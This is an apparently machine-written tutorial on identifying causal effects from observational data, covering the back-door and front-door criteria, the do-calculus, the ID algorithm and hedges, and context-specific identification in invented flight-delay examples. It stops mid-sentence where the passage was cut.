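# Identifying the causal effects of interventions on a system's internal states

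## What it means for a causal effect to be identifiable

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of interventions, such as the effect of a drug on patients or of a lower speed limit on the number of accidents. The data usually come from a system that no experimenter intervened on, where doctors chose whom to treat or drivers chose how fast to drive. A causal effect is identifiable when such data, together with stated assumptions about how the system works, leave only one possible value for it. If more than one value remains possible, the effect is unidentifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help.

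Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, include the need for such assumptions in their definition of the field. The classical theory deals with treatments that someone applies from outside the system, but the same question of identifiability applies to states inside the system, between the treatment and the outcome.

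### Seeing and doing

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model. It consists of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a drug. A quarter of the patients in their example have a natural resistance to some disease, which nobody records. The records show only whether a patient had hypertension (Z), took the drug (X) and survived (Y), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The functions amount to this:

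- Hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, and in 95% of them.
- Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest.
- With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

A causal graph records only which variables depend on which. Here one arrow runs from hypertension to the drug and another from the drug to survival. Resistance influences both hypertension and survival, so it is a hidden common cause, usually drawn as a double-headed arrow between the two. Pearl points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be zero. For instance, this graph has no double-headed arrow between the drug and survival, which rules out the possibility that doctors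 can sense resistance in some way other than by measuring blood pressure.

Among the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, or P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.74, compared with 32% of those who did not. Now suppose that a health authority gives the drug to everyone. The operation do(X=1) represents this policy by replacing the function for X with the constant 1, which cuts X off from its usual causes, and leaving the other functions alone. Only the resistant quarter of the population now survives, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25. If nobody gets the drug, 40% survive. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points, although the records show a difference of 42 points in its favour. The records are misleading because resistant patients make up 74% of those treated but only 25% of the whole population.

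P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to equal x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone made X equal x in every case. A randomised trial measures the latter because it assigns treatments at random. The two quantities can differ even when X has no effect on Y. In a dice game that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, a player sees only the sum and the difference of two dice. If the sum is two, both dice show one, so the difference is certain to be zero. But if someone reports the sum as two whatever the dice show, the dice do not change, and the probability of a zero difference stays at one in six.

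### Two models with the same data

With all the functions in hand, computing the effect of an intervention is routine. An investigator normally has the records and perhaps a graph, but not the functions. Pearl's definition of identifiability handles this by comparing models. Let A be a set of assumptions, such as a graph. Let P(M) be the distribution of the observed variables in model M, and let Q(M) be the estimand, meaning the exact quantity that the investigator wants. Then Q is identifiable given A if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A,

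P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) expresses the same condition by grouping the admissible models by observational distribution. The effect is identifiable if the estimand is constant within each group. Two admissible models with the same observational distribution but different effects are enough to prove that an effect is not identifiable. Proving that it is identifiable takes more work, because the argument must cover every model that fits the assumptions.

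Here is an invented example of such a pair of models. Let X be whether a person takes a food supplement and Y whether the person is in good health. In the causal model, a fair coin flip determines X, and Y equals X with probability 0.8. In the confounded model, a fair coin flip determines a hidden variable, wealth. X always equals wealth, Y equals wealth with probability 0.8, and the supplement has no effect on health.

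| | Causal model | Confounded model |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(X=1, Y=0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

No survey of X and Y, however large, can distinguish these models. Both fit a graph with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of the two, because an arrow allows for an effect of zero. The effect of X on Y is therefore unidentifiable in that graph. If the investigator can justify assuming that X and Y have no hidden common cause, that assumption rules out the confounded model, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) in every remaining model.

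The data still narrow the answer. Forty per cent of people take the supplement and are healthy, and another ten per cent take it and are unhealthy. An intervention that makes everyone take it changes nothing for either group. We don't know how the half who don't take it would respond, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. These bounds don't settle whether the supplement helps or harms.

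A treatment can affect an outcome with which it is uncorrelated, so spurious correlations are not the only danger. Bareinboim and colleagues also give two models in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent, each with probability 1/2. In one, the treatment has no effect. In the other, a quarter of the patients would recover only if treated, but none of them ever gets the treatment, so giving it to everyone raises recovery from 1/2 to 3/4. They also prove that for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another at all, a single hidden variable that drives all of them is enough to reproduce the data.

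Whether an effect is identifiable depends on the assumptions made and the kind of data available. Experiments can make an effect identifiable when observational data alone cannot. In *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) ask which experiments would do so at the lowest total cost. They prove that finding this set of experiments is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

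### The back-door criterion

Investigators most often establish identifiability by finding variables to adjust for. A back-door path is any chain of arrows between X and Y, whichever way the arrows point, that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association that X does not cause. In the drug example there is one: from the drug back to hypertension, from there back to resistance, and then forward to survival. Pearl's back-door criterion states that a set S of observed variables is sufficient for adjustment if

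1. no variable in S is a descendant of X, meaning that X influences none of them, directly or indirectly; and
2. S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

When both conditions hold, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s).

The sum is over all combinations of values s of the variables in S. Blocking the back-door paths makes treated and untreated cases comparable within each group that shares the same s, so P(y | do(x), s) equals P(y | x, s). Because X does not influence S, the intervention does not change the sizes of the groups, so the ordinary P(s) can be used as the weight.

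Hypertension satisfies the criterion in the drug example. Within a group of patients with the same hypertension status, whether someone gets the drug has nothing to do with resistance. All treated patients with hypertension survive, and so do 1.64% of the treated patients without it. Of the whole population, 23.75% have hypertension. The formula then gives

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25,

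which is the figure that came from the full model. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. Resistance itself appears nowhere in it, so the investigator never needs to measure the hidden common cause.

A set of adjustment variables S blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that sends out an arrow along it. A path is also blocked, without any adjustment, at a variable where two of its arrows collide, provided that neither this variable nor any of its descendants is in S. Adjusting for a collision point opens the path. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once we learn that at least one coin came up tails, the result of one coin carries information about the other. He therefore warns against the common practice of adjusting for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible, because adjusting for some of them adds bias.

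The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because the front-door formula can identify some effects through a variable between treatment and outcome even when no set of observed variables meets the criterion. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) presents an algorithm that returns a formula for the effect whenever the graph permits one and otherwise returns the structure that prevents it. The algorithm splits the graph into c-components, which are groups of variables linked through hidden common causes. If there are no hidden common causes, every effect in the graph can be identified by adjusting for the direct causes of X.

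### Positivity, and the difference between identification and estimation

The adjustment formula contains the term P(y | x, s), which is defined only if x and s sometimes occur together. Many results in the field therefore assume positivity, which means that every combination of values of the observed variables occurs with non-zero probability. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (Chen and Darwiche, 2025) makes this assumption. Shpitser and Pearl require only that the treatment value under study have non-zero probability given its observed direct causes, and that the investigator never condition on an event of probability zero.

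The drug example shows that the weaker requirement can be enough. No treated patient with hypertension dies, so one combination of values has probability zero and full positivity fails. But doctors sometimes treat patients without hypertension and sometimes leave hypertensive patients untreated, so every term in the formula is defined. If the doctors followed their rule without exception, giving the drug to all hypertensive patients and no one else, the records would contain nothing about how patients without hypertension respond to it. Their survival rate under treatment could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1. The effect would no longer be identifiable, even though the graph is the same.

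An effect is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Estimating it accurately from a finite sample is a separate problem. In a sample of 1,000 patients from the original example, about 76 would be treated patients without hypertension, and about one of these would survive. If four survived by chance, the estimate of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would be near 0.28, when the true value is 0.25. A larger sample reduces that error, but it doesn't help identify the food supplement's effect, because the causal and confounded models predict the same records at any sample size.

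Better statistical technique does not help with identification either. Pearl treats propensity scores, which group cases by their estimated probability of treatment, as an efficient way to estimate the right-hand side of the adjustment formula. If S fails the back-door criterion, they still estimate that expression, but it is not the causal effect. Causal assumptions also matter just as much in a large sample as in a small one, whereas a Bayesian prior over statistical parameters tends to matter less as data accumulate.

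### Two senses of "state"

Chen and Darwiche distinguish state-based causal effects from variable-based ones, where a state is a value of a variable. A state-based effect is the effect of one treatment value on one outcome value, while a variable-based effect covers all values of the treatment and the outcome. In one of their examples, a district has put speed limit signs on some of its streets, and officials want to know how far accidents would fall if every street had a limit. They need the effect of having a speed limit, but not the effect of taking down all the signs. Chen and Darwiche prove that, with only a graph and observational data, a state-based effect cannot be identifiable when the variable-based effect is not. It can be identifiable in such cases if the investigator knows something extra about particular values.

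An intervention can also act on something inside the system. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure lies between the treatment and the outcome, and its value in a given patient is an internal state. The records show each patient's blood pressure, but nobody set it, so we need to know whether the records are enough to work out what would happen if somebody did. The back-door criterion applies to blood pressure as it does to any other variable, with the original treatment now among the candidates for adjustment. Pearl gives a graph in which adjusting for the treatment is sufficient. Diet, exercise and a different drug can all bring blood pressure to the same value, but they may not have the same effect on strokes, so it is not obvious that "setting blood pressure to 120" describes a single intervention, a difficulty that hardly arises with a pill.

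Neural networks also have internal states, called activations, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers can overwrite an activation and run the rest of the computation, so they are seldom limited by a lack of experiments. Deciding what the result implies about how the network computes its output is harder.

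## Smoking, tar and cancer: intervening on a variable inside the system

Researchers can't set the amount of tar in a smoker's lungs, so they have to estimate its effect from records of people who chose for themselves whether to smoke. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, shows that such records can be enough. In his example, smoking (X) affects lung cancer (Y) only through the tar it leaves in the lungs (M). Smoking and cancer may also have a hidden common cause, an unrecorded genotype that leads to both a craving for nicotine and cancer.

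The graph has the arrows X → M → Y and a double-headed arrow between X and Y. The assumptions are again expressed by the missing arrows. Any effect of smoking on cancer goes through tar, and tar shares no hidden cause with either smoking or cancer.

Suppose that half the population smokes, and that 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. These figures are invented, as are the following cancer rates:

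| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smokers | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In these records 36% of smokers get cancer, compared with 14% of non-smokers. The rate is 38% among people with tar and 12% among people without it.

### Setting tar, then setting smoking

Only one back-door path leads from tar to cancer. It runs back to smoking, back again to the genotype and then forward to cancer. Smoking lies on this path and is not a descendant of tar, so it satisfies the back-door criterion:

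P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ P(y | x, m) P(x).

If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. If nobody had it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Tar therefore adds 20 percentage points. The other 6 points of the raw difference arise because people with tar are more likely to smoke, and therefore more likely to carry the genotype.

Adjustment doesn't work for smoking itself, because the only variable on the back-door path from smoking to cancer is the genotype, which nobody recorded. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar doesn't help either. The cancer rate is 10 percentage points higher among smokers in both columns of the table, but smoking can't affect cancer once tar is held fixed, so the genotype accounts for the whole difference.

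The records of tar are useful in another way. The only back-door path from smoking to tar passes through the genotype and cancer, and it is blocked at cancer because two arrows collide there. The effect of smoking on tar is therefore just P(m | x). Combining it with the effect of tar on cancer gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

Here x is the value the intervention imposes, while x′ runs over the values people chose for themselves. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.31. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.19. Smoking raises the rate by 12 points, a little over half of the 22-point difference in the raw data.

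A full model that reproduces the table exactly confirms the figures. In this model, half the population carries the genotype, and 75% of carriers smoke, compared with 25% of non-carriers. Everyone has a baseline cancer risk of 5%, to which tar adds 20 percentage points and the genotype another 20. Making everyone smoke doesn't change who carries the genotype, so the risk under compulsory smoking is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.31.

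Pearl proves that the formula is valid whenever

1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y;
2. no open back-door path leads from X to M; and
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

Much of the statistical literature warns against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects. Pearl points out that the investigator needs such a variable here, tar, but has to use it in two stages. Without the tar measurements, no survey could determine the effect of smoking on cancer, just as none could determine the effect of the food supplement on health.

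The formula also needs some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, researchers could not use the records to separate the effect of tar on cancer from that of the genotype.

### The do-calculus

Combining the two effects looks natural, but it needs a justification, because it can fail in other graphs. Pearl gives three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, known together as the do-calculus:

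- **Rule 1:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if z carries no further information about Y once X has been set and w is known.
- **Rule 2:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W block every back-door path from Z to Y.
- **Rule 3:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if setting Z makes no difference to Y once X has been set and w is known.

Each condition requires certain paths to be blocked in a graph with some arrows deleted. All three rules delete the arrows into X, because an intervention cuts X off from its causes. Rule 2 also deletes the arrows out of Z, which leaves only back-door paths from Z. Rule 3 instead deletes the arrows into Z, except those into members of Z that are ancestors of W.

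To derive the front-door formula, start from ordinary probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(y | m, do(x)) P(m | do(x)).

Rule 2 replaces P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x). No rule removes do(x) directly from the other term, P(y | m, do(x)), but Rule 2 can turn the observation m into an intervention, which gives P(y | do(m), do(x)). Rule 3 then deletes do(x), because smoking can't affect cancer while the tar is held fixed. This leaves P(y | do(m)), which was already found by adjusting for smoking.

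### When only one of the two effects is identifiable

In this graph the records determine both effects. Small changes to the graph can take away either one and leave the other.

| Assumptions | Setting tar | Setting smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking acts only through tar; a hidden cause affects smoking and cancer | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Smoking is randomised and acts only through tar; a hidden cause affects tar and cancer | Unidentifiable | Identifiable |
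| Smoking also acts directly; a hidden cause affects smoking and cancer | Identifiable | Unidentifiable |

Suppose a trial assigns smoking at random, but some people's lungs clear themselves better than others', which affects both tar and cancer. Randomisation makes P(y | do(x)) equal to P(y | x), where x is smoking and y is cancer. It does not guarantee the same equality when tar replaces smoking, because nobody recorded any variable on the path from tar to cancer through lung clearance.

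Two models can fit the same trial data but predict different cancer rates if everyone had tar. In both models, a fifth of people have tar whether or not they smoke, a fifth never have it, and the other three-fifths have it only if they smoke. The cancer rate in both is 0.35 among people with tar and 0.15 among people without. The models differ in how tar would affect the people who never have it. In the first model, tar would raise their risk to 0.35, and in the second, their risk would stay at 0.15. Since these people never have tar, the trial data are the same in both models, with a cancer rate of 0.31 if everyone smokes and 0.19 if nobody does. But if everyone had tar, the rate would be 0.35 in the first model and 0.31 in the second.

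The model with the immune group also shows that combining effects can give the wrong answer. Smoking gives 80% of people tar, and the cancer rate is 0.31 if everyone has tar and 0.15 if nobody does. Weighting these rates as in the front-door formula gives 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.278. The true rate if everyone is made to smoke is 0.31, because smoking gives tar to exactly the people tar can harm.

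Now go back to the original records, without a trial, and drop the assumption that smoking acts only through tar. Smoking still blocks the back-door paths from tar to cancer, so the effect of tar is still 0.35 against 0.15. The effect of smoking is no longer determined. The 10 points that separate smokers from non-smokers with the same tar could come from the genotype, in which case setting smoking gives 0.31 against 0.19. They could equally be direct harm from the smoke, with no genotype involved, and then the raw figures of 0.36 against 0.14 are correct. (Dividing such an effect into the part that goes through tar and the part that does not is a further problem, that of natural direct and indirect effects, which Shpitser (2020), in *Identification in Causal Models With Hidden Variables*, reviews.)

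Pearl concludes that identifying the effect of X on Y does not require identifying every link between them. Identifying every link is also not always enough. In one of his graphs, which has two intermediate variables, the effects of X on each intermediate variable and of each intermediate variable on Y are all identifiable, but the total effect of X on Y is not. In linear models, however, the coefficients of the separate links determine every effect.

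### C-components and the children of X

The back-door and front-door criteria cover particular arrangements of arrows. In *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, Tian and Pearl (2002) used c-components to obtain a much more general result. In the front-door graph, the genotype puts smoking and cancer in one c-component, and tar forms another by itself.

Each c-component S has a c-factor, written Q[S]. It is the distribution of the variables in S when an intervention sets all the other observed variables. C-factors are useful because the records always determine them for the c-components of the full graph, even when they leave other effects open. To compute one, list the variables so that causes come before their effects, take the probability of each member of S given everything earlier in the list, and multiply. With the order X, M, Y this gives

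Q[M] = P(m | x) and Q[X, Y] = P(x) P(y | x, m).

Their product is P(x, m, y), the distribution of the records.

Setting X removes from this product the mechanism that produces X. That mechanism sits inside the c-factor of the component to which X belongs, mixed up with the hidden causes. If none of the children of X is in the same component, nothing else in the c-factor responds to X, and summing the c-factor over all values of X has the same result as removing the mechanism. In the front-door graph,

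P(m, y | do(x)) = P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′, m),

and summing over m gives the front-door formula. If X and one of its children do share a component, Tian and Pearl prove that the effect cannot be recovered. The effect of setting a single variable X on all the other variables is therefore identifiable if and only if no chain of double-headed arrows connects X to any of its children.

The condition is easy to check in the modified graphs. In the trial, smoking has no double-headed arrows, but a double-headed arrow connects tar to its child, cancer. When smoking acts directly on cancer, cancer becomes a child of smoking, and the genotype connects the two.

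An investigator studying one outcome can apply the same test after deleting every variable that is not an ancestor of that outcome. Smoking might share a hidden cause with yellow teeth, for example, but that does not matter for identifying smoking's effect on cancer if yellow teeth do not influence cancer. For a single outcome, the test is sufficient but not necessary, because some effects that fail it are still identifiable.

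### IDENTIFY and ID

Deciding every case requires an algorithm, which can also handle several treatments at once. Huang and Valtorta's *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, first presented in 2006) describes one built around a procedure called IDENTIFY.

1. Delete the variables that the intervention sets. Keep the outcome and those of its ancestors that still lead to it, and call this set D.
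2. Split D into the c-components that it has after the deletion. The answer is the product of their c-factors, summed over everything in D except the outcome.
3. Each piece C lies inside some c-component T of the full graph, and the records give Q[T]. To get from Q[T] to Q[C], find the set A of variables in T that belong to C or are ancestors of C, using only the arrows inside T.
   - If A equals C, sum Q[T] over all the other variables in T. The result is Q[C].
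   - If A equals T, stop and report failure.
   - Otherwise, sum out the variables outside A, find the c-component of what is left that contains C, compute its c-factor, and repeat step 3 with that component as T.

For the effect of smoking in the front-door graph, D consists of tar and cancer, which are in separate components once smoking is removed. Q[M] is available immediately. Cancer shares a component with smoking in the full graph, but no arrow connects the two directly because smoking affects cancer only through tar. Smoking can therefore be summed out, which gives Q[Y] = Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′, m). This is also the effect of setting tar, so the algorithm computes the effect of the internal state as a step in computing the effect of the treatment.

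In the trial, tar and cancer share a hidden cause, so they are in the same component, whose c-factor is P(m | x) P(y | x, m). Summing over tar gives P(y | x) without using the effect of setting tar. To compute that effect, IDENTIFY would have to extract the c-factor of cancer from the c-factor of the component. Tar is an ancestor of cancer in that component, so A equals T and the procedure fails. It fails for the same reason on the effect of smoking when smoking acts on cancer directly.

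Shpitser and Pearl organize the same ideas into the seven-line ID algorithm. Each call runs the first line that applies. X now stands for all the variables still to be set, and Y for the outcomes.

1. If X is empty, sum the distribution over everything except Y and return the result.
2. If some variables are not ancestors of Y, discard them and call the algorithm again.
3. If some other variables could not influence Y once X is set, add them to X and call it again. Setting them changes nothing.
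4. If the variables outside X form several c-components, solve for each one separately, multiply the answers and sum over the variables that are neither in X nor in Y.
5. If the whole graph is a single c-component, report failure.
6. If the variables outside X are a c-component of the whole graph, return their c-factor, summed over those that are not in Y.
7. If they are only part of a larger c-component, keep that component alone, take its c-factor as the new distribution and call the algorithm again.

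*On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) traces these calls for the front-door graph. Line 4 splits the problem into a branch for tar and a branch for cancer. The tar branch runs line 2, which discards cancer, and then line 6, which returns P(m | x). The cancer branch runs line 7, which isolates smoking and cancer, then line 2, which sums out smoking, and finally line 1. The outer sum in the front-door formula comes from line 4 and the inner one from line 2. If the hidden cause affects tar and cancer instead of smoking and cancer, line 6 alone returns the effect. Lodato and colleagues also prove that line 4 runs at most once. Their bound on the number of calls implies that a graph with n variables needs at most n² + 2 calls when the effect is identifiable.

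### Hedges, and what completeness means

When ID fails, it returns a hedge, the structure that caused the failure. A hedge is two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each group, and no variable has more than one child in its group. Both groups end in the same variables, which are outcomes or influence them. Only the larger group contains at least one variable that the intervention sets. In the simplest hedge, smoking has a direct arrow to cancer and shares a hidden cause with it. The larger group is smoking and cancer, and the smaller is cancer alone.

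Shpitser and Pearl prove that a hedge blocks identification by using coin flips to build two models that produce the same records but give different results under intervention. For the simplest hedge, let a fair coin determine the hidden cause, and let X always equal it. In the first model, Y is 1 when X and the hidden cause differ and 0 when they agree. In the second, Y is always 0. X and the hidden cause never differ in the records, so the recorded Y is always 0 in both models. If X is set to 1, it differs from the hidden cause half the time, so Y is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

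They also prove the converse, that if an effect is unidentifiable, the graph contains a hedge for that effect or for the effect of some of the treatments on some of the outcomes. ID is therefore complete, meaning that if it fails, no other method can find a formula from the same graph and records.

In 1995 Pearl left open whether his three rules could derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved in 2006 that they can, and Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently the same year. Huang and Valtorta showed that each step of their algorithm, which finds a formula for every identifiable effect, follows from the rules and ordinary probability. Their proof needs only rules 2 and 3. Rule 1 is redundant because, whenever it applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an intervention and rule 3 can then delete it.

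Completeness depends on the investigator's assumptions. The theorems allow any functions that fit the graph, and they count an effect as identifiable only if a formula gives it for every value of the treatment and every distribution without zeros. Further knowledge can make an effect identifiable even when ID rejects it.

Assumptions about the functions can also help. Suppose that in the trial each unit of tar changes everyone's risk of cancer by the same amount. Pearl notes that the effect of tar on cancer is then the effect of randomised smoking on cancer divided by its effect on tar, which here is 0.12 / 0.6, or 20 percentage points. But if a fifth of people are immune to tar, the true average effect is 16 points, and no one could detect the mistake from the trial data.

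### Bounds and experiments

Without such an assumption, the trial still limits how large the effect of tar can be, by the same reasoning as for the food supplement. Among the people assigned to smoke, 80% have tar, and 28% have both tar and cancer. We don't know how many of the other 20% would get cancer if they had tar, so the cancer rate if everyone had tar would be between 28% and 48%. Similarly, the results for the group assigned not to smoke imply that the rate if no one had tar would be between 12% and 32%. Tar could therefore lower the cancer rate by up to 4 percentage points or raise it by up to 36.

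The bounds are this wide because smoking and tar don't always occur together. If everyone assigned to smoke had tar and nobody else did, the upper and lower bounds would be equal. The front-door formula, by contrast, requires some smokers without tar, because the investigator has to separate the effect of tar from that of a cause of smoking, which randomisation has already done in the trial.

An experiment that assigned tar at random would measure tar's effect on cancer even if the two share hidden causes. It would not identify the effect of smoking in the graph where smoking also affects cancer directly, because the genotype would still influence who smokes.

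Sometimes we can identify a variable's effect by randomising a different variable. Pearl suggests assigning people's diets to learn how cholesterol affects heart disease. This works if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and if the effect of cholesterol becomes identifiable once diet is randomised. Randomising smoking can similarly identify the effect of tar on cancer. Suppose that one hidden cause affects smoking and tar, and another affects smoking and cancer. The effect of tar is then unidentifiable from records alone, because adjusting for smoking opens a path between the two hidden causes. Randomising smoking stops both hidden causes from affecting it, so within the trial P(y | do(m)) equals P(y | m). This fails in the trial described earlier, because the hidden cause there affects tar itself.

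Akbari and colleagues review earlier results showing that the do-calculus remains complete when the data include experiments on other variables. They treat the choice of which experiments to run as a hitting-set problem, in which the goal is to find the lowest-cost set of variables that includes at least one from each of the sets derived from hedges. They also prove that even approximating the minimum cost to within less than a logarithmic factor is computationally hard.

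## Flight delays: using knowledge of which values are possible

A context-specific independence holds only when some other variable has a particular value. An investigator may know which influences are absent on short flights and which are absent on long flights, but this knowledge covers all flights only if every flight is either short or long. A complete list of the values that a variable can take is called a state constraint. Chen and Darwiche show that such a list can make an effect identifiable, but only in combination with other knowledge.

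### A list of values does not help on its own

If the investigator has only a graph, observational data and state constraints, the constraints don't change which causal effects can be identified. Chen and Darwiche prove this for semi-Markovian graphs, in which every hidden variable has exactly two children and no causes of its own, like the genotype in the smoking example.

The proof starts from Shpitser and Pearl's coin-flip models. When an effect can't be identified from a graph, there are two such models that produce the same records but different effects, and every variable in them has only two values. If a variable has the values "short" and "long", we can add a third by relabeling a random tenth of the short flights "medium". Medium flights behave exactly like short ones, so the two models still produce the same records but different effects. Repeating this extends the list of values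 to any length.

Context-specific independences can break the first step of this argument, because the two-valued models may violate them.

### Short flights and long flights

Chen and Darwiche illustrate this with a small model of flight delays. It has a treatment X, an outcome Y, the length of the flight (A) and the country of departure (U), which nobody records. Country and flight length both influence X and Y, and X influences Y. The country is a hidden common cause of X and Y, so the graph alone does not identify the effect. The investigator also knows two things:

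- On short flights, the country does not affect X.
- On long flights, the country does not affect Y.

The confounding path runs from X back to the country and then forward to Y. The country does not affect X on short flights, and it does not affect Y on long flights, so the path is closed in both cases. If every flight is either short or long, the effect of X on Y is identifiable.

To derive the formula, split the effect by flight length. Nothing in the graph influences flight length, so setting X does not change how many flights are short:

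P(y | do(x)) = Σₐ P(a) P(y | do(x), a).

Within each length no open back-door path remains, so P(y | do(x), a) equals P(y | x, a). Hence

P(y | do(x)) = P(short) P(y | x, short) + P(long) P(y | x, long).

Here are some invented records:

| | Share of all flights | Share with X=1 | Rate of Y=1 when X=0 | Rate of Y=1 when X=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Long flights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

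Setting X to 1 on every flight gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. Setting it to 0 gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. The effect is therefore 14 percentage points. The raw rates of 49% and 26% differ by more, 23 points, because X=1 is more common on long flights.

The formula looks like ordinary adjustment for flight length, but flight length does not satisfy the back-door criterion because it does not lie on the path through the country.

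### A third length

Suppose some flights are medium-length and neither independence applies to them. Chen and Darwiche prove that without a constraint on flight length, the records do not determine the effect of any value of X on any value of Y.

Both models make the three flight lengths equally common. On short and long flights, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On medium flights, Y in the first model is nearly always 0 if X equals the country, coded 0 or 1, and nearly always 1 if they differ. In the second model, Y on medium flights is nearly always 0 either way. X always equals the country on the medium flights in the records, so both models produce the same records. If someone sets X to 0 on every flight, X and the country differ on half the medium flights. The probability that Y is 0 is then 0.50 in the first model and 0.66 in the second. The two-length formula, extended to the third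 length, gives 0.66 for both.

How much this matters depends on how common medium flights are. Setting X to 0 changes nothing on medium flights that already have X=0, so the uncertainty comes only from those with X=1. In the counterexample these are a sixth of all flights, which leaves a range from 0.498 to 0.665. The two models lie close to its ends. If medium flights were 5% of the total and half of them had X=1, the range would be 2.5 percentage points wide. The effect would still be unidentifiable in the strict sense, but many investigators could accept a range that narrow.

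### Identifiable for low-cost, unidentifiable for high-cost

In this first model, the state constraint makes the effect of every value of X identifiable at once. In a more detailed model of flight delays, Chen and Darwiche show that it can do so for one value and not for another. X is now low-cost or high-cost, and it affects Y only through an intermediate variable A. The weather, B, also affects Y. Each pair among X, A and Y has its own hidden common cause: U₁ for X and A, U₂ for A and Y, and U₃ for X and Y. The investigator knows that

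- if X is low-cost, U₁ does not affect A;
- if it rains, U₃ does not affect Y; and
- if it snows, A does not affect Y.

The state constraint is that the weather is always either rain or snow.

Consider making every flight low-cost. When it rains, U₁ no longer reaches A and U₃ no longer reaches Y, so X shares no active hidden cause with anything that follows from it. The rate among flights that were low-cost anyway is therefore the right one. When it snows, X cannot affect Y at all, because its only route runs through A. The right figure is then the rate among all flights in snow. (The rate among low-cost flights in snow would be wrong, since U₃ still influences both X and Y.) Putting the two together,

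P(y | do(low-cost)) = P(rain) P(y | low-cost, rain) + P(snow) P(y | snow).

If it rains on 70% of flights and snows on the other 30%, and the rate of Y is 0.2 in rain and 0.6 in snow, the answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

For high-cost flights, the snow term is the same, but the rain term can't be identified from the recorded data because U₁ still influences both X and A. Two invented models show why. In both, U₁ is a fair coin, and X is high-cost on 90% of flights with heads and 10% of flights with tails. In the first model, A equals 1 on half of high-cost flights, regardless of the coin. In the second, A equals 1 on 45% of high-cost flights with heads and 95% of those with tails. Because 90% of recorded high-cost flights have heads, A equals 1 on half of them in both models. If every flight were made high-cost, only half would have heads, and A would equal 1 on 50% of flights in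 the first model but 70% in the second. In rain, this difference carries over to Y.

We therefore cannot use the records to compare an all-low-cost policy with an all-high-cost one, but we can compare the all-low-cost policy with the present situation, because the records include the current rate of Y. The officials in the speed-limit example wanted this kind of comparison.

If a third kind of weather were possible, even the low-cost result would no longer hold. In Chen and Darwiche's counterexample, 90% of flights have weather that is neither rain nor snow, and the probability in question is 0.50 in one model and 0.94 in the other.

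### Context-partitions and ID-CSI-STATE

Both derivations work by splitting the question into cases. ID-CSI, the first of two algorithms by Chen and Darwiche, tests single-value effects (those of one treatment value on one outcome value) under context-specific independences, but it does not split the question by itself. If the question is about the effect of X=1 on Y=1, it mentions no flight length, and ID-CSI cannot combine what holds on short flights with what holds on long ones. Chen and Darwiche's second algorithm, ID-CSI-STATE, adds the missing values to the question:

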